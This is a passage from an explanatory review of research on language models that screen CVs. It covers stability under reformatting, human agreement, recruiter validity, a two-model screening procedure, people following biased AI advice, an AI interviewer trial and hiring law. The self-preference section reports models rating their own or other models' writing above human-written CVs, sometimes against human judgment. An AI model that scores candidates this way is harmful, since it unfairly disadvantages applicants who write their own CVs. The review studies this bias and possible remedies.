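| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

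The keyword program was by far the most stable of these but the worst at finding the stronger applicant. It was stable because the altered CVs kept most of the phrases it searches for. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at finding the stronger applicant, but nearly three in ten of its results changed when the presentation changed.

Part of Llama's instability may be random variation, since the paper reports no second run on unaltered CVs. But presentation could matter more in real hiring than in this experiment, which altered both CVs in a pair in the same way. Real applicants use different templates and get different help with their writing, so a polished CV can compete with a plain one.

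The researchers broke down the results by type of alteration for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Scrambled layout changed 47% of the results, AI polish 40%, paragraphs 38% and padding 25%. Qwen was not clearly better than keyword matching at finding the stronger applicant, so this ranking may not hold for other models. Still, an employer should check that its software extracts text from CVs correctly before blaming the model for odd scores.

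### Models that favour their own writing

Many applicants now use a language model to write or polish their CVs, and an employer may use the same model to judge them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives those applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 CVs that people wrote before language models became common, and had nine models each write a new opening summary from the rest of the CV. They then showed each model the original summary and its own, in random order, and asked it to pick the stronger one.

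The researchers measured self-preference as the difference between two probabilities:

self-preference = P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the human one)

After adjustment for differences in length, tone and other signs of quality, self-preference was between 67% and 82% for the five larger models. A value of 82% means that the model picked its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Xu, Li and Jiang's earlier, shorter version of the study gave the range as 68% to 92%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed no self-preference.

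The adjustment can't account for everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked 18 people to compare summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B usually chose their own summary even when these people judged the human-written one better.

Most of this self-preference is probably a preference for writing by language models in general. When the alternative summary came from another model, the adjusted self-preference was much weaker. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 to 16 points, Llama showed little preference, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own.

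To estimate the effect on interviews, the researchers created pools of ten CVs by entering five applicants twice, once with a human-written summary and once with the model's. The model had to shortlist four CVs from each pool. Across 24 occupations, CVs with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If 60% means 1.6 times as likely, these CVs took about 2.5 of the four places, compared with the two expected if the model had no preference. If it is the difference between the two versions' shares of the shortlist, like the main measure, they took 3.2.

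This setup exaggerates what would happen in a real pool, where applicants don't compete against copies of themselves and most differ in ways that matter more than the summary. In the earlier paired test, the model didn't see a job description or the rest of the CV, so it had only the writing to judge.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* also tested two remedies.

| Self-preference | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
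| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Told to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote it | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

Much of the vote's effect could come from added noise, although it looks like the better remedy. If the two small models voted at random, they would agree half the time and decide the result, and the large model would have the deciding vote the other half. This alone would halve any preference the large model has, including its preference for summaries that really are better. GPT-4o's self-preference would fall from 82% to 41%. The study reports the drop in self-preference but not whether the panel made better choices.

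Newer models show smaller effects when they have more information about the candidate. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer when the scoring models saw only the letter, had an advantage of 0.45 points over the average writer. The largest such advantage was 0.12 points when they also saw the CV. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own letters by 0.22 points, the most of any model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't favour its own at all.

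The models largely gave high scores to the same letters. Letters scored higher when they closely matched the job advertisement and were easy to read, and features like these explained almost all the differences between writers. The two small models that ran on the researchers' own computers did worst.

Pagan and colleagues then simulated the worst case, in which all 25 stronger candidates for a job used Llama-3.1-8B to write their letters and all 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. The difference in models pushed 1.8 more of the stronger candidates out of the top half, in addition to the two or so who would have dropped out when the letters were added even if everyone had used the same model. The effect should be smaller in a real pool, where strong and weak applicants use a mixture of tools. The study included no letters written by people, so it doesn't show whether the large disadvantage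 that Xu, Li and Jiang found for human writing has gone away.

### Agreement with human raters

Many studies check whether the model agrees with people, which avoids the need for a known right answer. Vaishampayan and colleagues did this with their 736 real CVs from applicants for project management, accounting, sales and engineering jobs. GPT-4 and four students each rated every CV from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the researchers averaged the students' ratings.

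| Criterion | Correlation between GPT-4 and people | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work experience | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Skills | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Certifications | 0.34 | 0.04 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The students had a kappa of 0.79 with one another, and their ratings closely matched those of three industry experts on a sample of 60 CVs. But the students had met to agree on how to apply the criteria to each job, while GPT-4 got only the scale and a summary of the job description.

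Many of the disagreements came from this missing guidance. When a job required no certifications and the applicant had none, the students gave a 3 for meeting the requirements and GPT-4 gave a 1. No rule covered such cases, so neither score was wrong. In other disagreements, GPT-4 was clearly wrong. It treated one job requiring a bachelor's degree as if it required only a high school diploma.

The researchers then took 198 CVs with unusually large disagreements and gave GPT-4 scoring criteria, steps to follow and an example. Exact matches on certifications rose from 34 to 122, but matches on skills rose only from 42 to 57. Some of this improvement might have come from simply asking again, because the researchers had chosen these CVs for their disagreements. The gain for certifications is too big for that to be the main reason, and it suggests a low correlation can reflect an incomplete prompt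 as much as poor judgment.

### Are recruiters' ratings the right standard?

A model's agreement with human recruiters shows that its ratings are valid only if the recruiters' own ratings are valid. Zhang, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Resumes for Selection*, compared recruiters' ratings of CVs with later job performance and staff turnover for 40 nurse applicants in the United States and 204 sales applicants in China. The ratings had almost no relationship with either outcome, with correlations of around 0.04 to 0.07. Giving the recruiters a more structured way to rate the CVs didn't help.

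If recruiters' ratings are that uninformative, a model that reproduced them perfectly would be just as bad at predicting who will do the job well. Even a better model can't recover information that is missing from a CV, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that CVs are part of the problem because they contain irrelevant personal details and little information about how well someone did in past jobs.

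The evidence is not strong enough to dismiss recruiters' judgment altogether. With 40 nurses, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily produce a result close to zero. With 204 salespeople, the margin of error is about 0.14. Employers also see only how the people they hire perform. If most of those people had good CVs, the narrow range of ratings would hide some of the relationship between ratings and performance.

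The same gap in the data makes it hard to test a model. Nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job, so nobody can tell whether the rejection was a mistake. Castleman and colleagues cite an investigation of 18 companies selling automated hiring assessments, which found that only one had published validation studies. None of the language model experiments described here measured how applicants later performed in the job.

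An employer could collect some of this evidence by having a model score applicants, hiding the scores from everyone involved in hiring, and comparing the scores with performance reviews a year later. To learn whether the model would wrongly reject good candidates, the employer would also have to hire some applicants with low scores. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.2 between scores and reviews would take about 190 hires in similar jobs, more than most employers make in a year.

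## Adding a candidate-side model or a human reviewer

Most employers hire too few people to find out whether a model's scores predict job performance, but they can change the procedure around the model. Two changes that researchers have tested are having a second model argue for the applicant and leaving the final decision to a person.

### One model for the employer and one for the candidate

In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) compared two ways of screening the same applicants. The first gives the model the job advertisement and the CV in a single request. The model gives one score from the employer's perspective and one from the candidate's, and the applicant passes if the average is at least 0.75, so a high score can make up for a low one.

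The second procedure uses two copies of the model. One acts for the employer and receives only the advertisement, while the other acts for the candidate and receives only the CV.

1. Software compares the skills in the two documents. If the CV lists fewer than 10% of the required skills, the applicant fails immediately.
2. The employer's copy opens with a fixed message about the job, and the candidate's copy replies with evidence from the CV.
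3. The two take turns. Neither receives the other's document, so all the evidence has to pass through their messages, and each question needs an answer before the topic can change. The two scores start at 0.40 and change as the exchange continues.
4. Software applies fixed rules to the scores. The main route to a pass requires 0.75, with some allowance for scores that stay above 0.65, and a high score on one side can't make up for a low one on the other. An applicant can't pass before the third round. Exchanges normally end by the eighth round and always by the twelfth.

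For the invented payroll job, one question from the employer's copy might be whether Dana Whitlock has two years' payroll experience, and the candidate's copy could cite her four years at Harlow Foods. If the next question were about pension rules, the candidate's copy would have no evidence, because her CV doesn't mention them and the copy can't contact her.

Gao and Jiang took 200 job advertisements from LinkedIn and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, write three CVs for each, making 600 pairs of advertisements and CVs. The strong CVs covered at least 80% of the required skills and the borderline ones about 60%. The weak CVs described people in the wrong field. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then screened every pair with both procedures.

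The two-model procedure raised the pass rate for applicants from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5, and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Opus. No weak CV passed under either procedure. The table shows the results for the other CVs, with 200 in each row.

| Model | CVs | Passed, single request | Passed, two models | Newly passed | Newly failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Strong | 192 | 186 | 0 | 6 |
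| GPT-5.5 | Borderline | 8 | 50 | 42 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | Strong | 189 | 184 | 5 | 10 |
| Opus 4.7 | Borderline | 15 | 29 | 19 | 5 |

With Opus, 39 applicants got a different result, but the total number who passed rose by only nine. Some applicants who had passed before now failed, so the procedure had not simply become more lenient.

Some of these reversals were random. Gao and Jiang reran all 21 reversals among the strong CVs, and only six gave opposite results every time. Thirteen of the other 15 disappeared because the two-model procedure gave a different decision when rerun.

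### Whether the same applicants pass again

The researchers then ran both procedures three times on 191 borderline CVs, leaving out the nine that had failed the skills check. With GPT-5.5, 4.5% of single-request decisions and 26.2% of two-model decisions were passes. With Opus, the figures were 6.5% and 16.1%.

To allow for this difference in leniency, Gao and Jiang lowered GPT-5.5's single-request cut-off to 0.59, which gave both procedures 150 passes, but the two procedures still passed different applicants. Of the applicants who passed in either of two runs, 66% to 87% passed in both when the runs used the same procedure, compared with only 35% to 43% when they used different procedures. Forty-three applicants passed all three runs of the single request and 36 passed all three runs of the two-model procedure, but only 24 were in both groups.

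The researchers also checked whether applicants who had passed three times would do so again in three new runs:

recurrence = applicants who passed all three new runs ÷ applicants who had passed all three original runs

The table combines the results for both models.

| Procedure | Who had passed all three original runs | Recurrence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models | Applicants who also did so with a single request | 34 of 36 (94%) |
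| Two models | Everyone else | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Single request | Applicants who also did so with two models | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Single request | Everyone else | 31 of 35 (89%) |

Overall, recurrence was similar, at 80% for the two-model procedure and 85% for the single request. It was lowest, at 55%, for applicants whom only the two-model procedure consistently passed. These applicants could still have been likely to pass any single run, since someone with an 82% chance of passing each run would pass three in a row 55% of the time. There were only 20 such cases, and with Opus alone the gap could easily be chance.

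### Whether the two-model procedure is better

Gao and Jiang don't claim that either procedure makes better decisions. Their labels describe how they built the CVs, and there were no real applicants whose later work could show which decisions were better. With GPT-5.5, the two-model procedure added 42 applicants who had about 60% of the required skills and removed six who had at least 80%. An employer who needs every advertised skill would consider this a worse result, but one whose advertisement asks for too much might welcome it.

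The reason so many borderline applicants passed is also unclear. One rule was supposed to keep the employer's copy asking questions until the exchange had confirmed 80% of the required skills, and an applicant whose CV covered only 60% should not have reached that threshold. The candidate's copy may have presented related experience as proof of a missing skill, or the rule may not have applied to every way an applicant could pass. An employer considering such a system should read some of the exchanges to find out.

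The exchange itself may not explain the differences, because the two-model procedure also had its own pass rules and skills check, and it used about nine requests per borderline applicant instead of one. A fairer test would give a single model the same number of requests to reconsider its decision.

In real hiring, an applicant's own model might help by adding work samples or explaining a career gap, but it could also exaggerate. In this experiment, the candidate's copy of the model had instructions to use only evidence from the CV, and every applicant had an equally capable model. If applicants supplied their own models, those models might not be limited to the CV or equally capable.

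### People who receive biased advice

Most employers would rather have a person check the model's work, and with good reason. Zhao and Wei examined 40 works on AI recruitment and found none establishing that a system could safely make the final employment decision. But a reviewer who has already read the model's advice may just follow it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this at the University of Washington in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform, gave each four hiring tasks, and got usable data from 528. In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, and then chose three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to White men and two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Names and membership of student and cultural associations indicated race. These four candidates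 were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable.

Participants therefore had to choose either two White men and one other man, or one White man and two other men. The researchers discarded any task in which someone picked the unsuitable candidate.

Participants did the first task without advice. In the other three, they saw recommendations that appeared to come from an AI, although the researchers had set them in advance. In the neutral condition, the advice was to choose one man from each group. In the severely biased condition, it was to choose both men from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice either matched or reversed the preferences the researchers had measured in three real language models. These three models favoured White men for both kinds of job, unlike most of the newer models in the name audits described earlier.

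The table shows how often the advice favoured White men and how often participants chose two of them. The higher-paid jobs included nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and the lower-paid ones included housekeeper and usher.

| Advice | Higher-paid: advice | Higher-paid: people | Lower-paid: advice | Lower-paid: people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
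| Moderate, as in real models | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
| Moderate, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, matching stereotypes | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| Severe, against stereotypes | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

When the advice was neutral or moderate, the participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. They slightly resisted severe advice, but still followed it about 90% of the time for the higher-paid jobs, whichever group it favoured.

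These figures probably exaggerate how closely recruiters would follow bad advice. The four main candidates were equally qualified and the simulated AI never recommended the unsuitable one, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would choose a clearly weaker applicant because a model recommended them. Most participants were also probably not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices.

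They also had little chance to notice the bias, because each person received severely biased advice only once, and two recommendations for men of the same race are weak evidence of a pattern. A recruiter who saw similar recommendations for 50 vacancies might become suspicious. But that recruiter might see only a few vacancies at a time, and other work could make following the advice more tempting.

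### What made people less likely to follow the advice

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, to see whether they associate some races with high status more readily than others. These participants chose Black and Hispanic men about 13% more often for the higher-paid jobs. The University of Washington described this as a 13% drop in bias and suggested including such tests in training for hiring.

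The evidence for this is weak. The order of the tasks affected how participants' choices varied with the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The reported effect also combines results across every kind of advice, including no advice, so it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow a biased recommendation.

Distrust of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to their decisions, severely biased advice changed choices by an average of only 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Perhaps they recognised the familiar kind of bias and missed the other. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

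Employers could also have reviewers record their own choices before they see the model's. Wilson and colleagues did not test this, but their participants chose fairly evenly without advice.

An employer could test whether the advice improves decisions by borrowing a design from *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment on AI-assisted recruitment. In one of its tests, every candidate took an AI interview, but only some recruiters received the resulting report. The hiring managers who later interviewed the candidates never saw the reports and didn't know about the experiment, so neither could influence their judgments.

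### An AI interviewer, with people making the decisions

A much larger experiment used AI to interview applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, on about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent used a language model to produce its questions and told applicants at the start that it was an AI.

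Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, and all applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% received an offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI. That is about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants, or a 12% increase. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, partly because more of them received offers. Among people who had accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely both to start and to be there a month later.

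The extra hires don't seem to have been worse, although a month is a short time to judge by. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The AI-led interviews may have given recruiters more useful information. They covered more topics on average, although the share that counted as comprehensive rose only from 39% to 42%. Applicants' answers also had more of the features that predicted an offer in human-led interviews. Recruiters scored the AI-led interviews higher, mainly by giving fewer low scores, but they relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding.

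Separating interviewing from judging could also explain the result. Recruiters who conducted an interview judged it themselves, whereas those judging an AI interview had not taken part in it. Adding a group in which one human recruiter interviewed and another decided would have tested this.

Applicants did not seem to object much to AI interviews. When they had a choice, 78% chose the AI, though they had lower average test scores than those who chose a human. Fewer applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination (3.3% compared with 6.0%). However, 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7%. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

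PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post as the company's chief AI economist.

The AI in this experiment interviewed applicants but didn't screen them, although Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes the experiment as an evaluation of "machine screening". An interviewer collects evidence, while a screener decides how much that evidence matters and whether it is enough. A model could be good at asking every applicant the same clear questions but bad at judging the answers, and the experiment tested only the questioning. It therefore provides no evidence that a model told to act as a recruiter would make good decisions about CVs.

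This also explains why the results don't conflict with those from Washington, where the simulated AI gave people its conclusions. The voice agent gave recruiters a conversation to judge for themselves. An employer who wants a model's help without its opinion might have it collect or organise evidence without making a recommendation, although a biased selection of evidence could still influence the reviewer.

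### Job-relatedness and the four-fifths comparison in US law

Having a person make the final decision doesn't remove the employer's legal duties. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes that the same question applies to any screening device under the Civil Rights Act of 1964: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Lawyers call this job-relatedness, which is close to what researchers call validity.

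The question arises in disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that disadvantage a group whether or not the employer intended it. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the usual steps. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice caused a significant statistical gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

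The four-fifths comparison is a rough test for such a gap. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Washington experiment shows why employers should apply it to the shortlist after human review as well as to the model's recommendations. Let p be the share of participants who chose two White men and one other man. Since everyone chose three of the four qualified candidates, the selection rate was (1 + p)/2 for White men and (2 − p)/2 for the others. When White men had the higher rate, this gives:

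impact ratio = (2 − p) ÷ (1 + p)

For the higher-paid jobs, moderate advice in favour of White men raised p to about 0.75, which gives a ratio of 1.25 ÷ 1.75, or 0.71. Severe advice raised p to about 0.90, which gives a ratio of 0.58. Both ratios are below 0.8, even though a person made every decision. Without advice, the two groups' selection rates were almost equal.

The guidelines may not last much longer. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that they were unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, its opinion would treat selection procedures as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary, a much easier standard for employers to meet. The US Office of Personnel Management has since removed references to the guidelines from its rules on federal hiring. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To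 Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House, for review, its own proposal to withdraw the guidelines.

Withdrawing the guidelines would not change the Civil Rights Act. According to the EEOC's 2026 regulatory plan, the part of the Act that covers employment lets the commission issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The guidelines were therefore always an interpretation of the law. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes the EEOC's agenda as a statement of intent that leaves existing law in place. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts either, so an employer still has reason to measure group differences and keep evidence that its criteria suit the job.

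### New York City's audit rule and the EU AI Act

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have an automated hiring tool independently audited for bias no more than a year before using it. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and the audit doesn't have to show that the tool picks better candidates.

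The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The Washington results are a reason to doubt any employer's argument that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters treat the model's score as one factor among several. People can follow a recommendation closely even when they say it was unimportant.

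The EU AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. An employer that uses one must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about its use. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Employers should check the current version of the Act for the date.

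The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. Providers must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. A recruiter who has four minutes to review five CVs may not have enough time to find a reason to overrule the model, even with the authority to do so.
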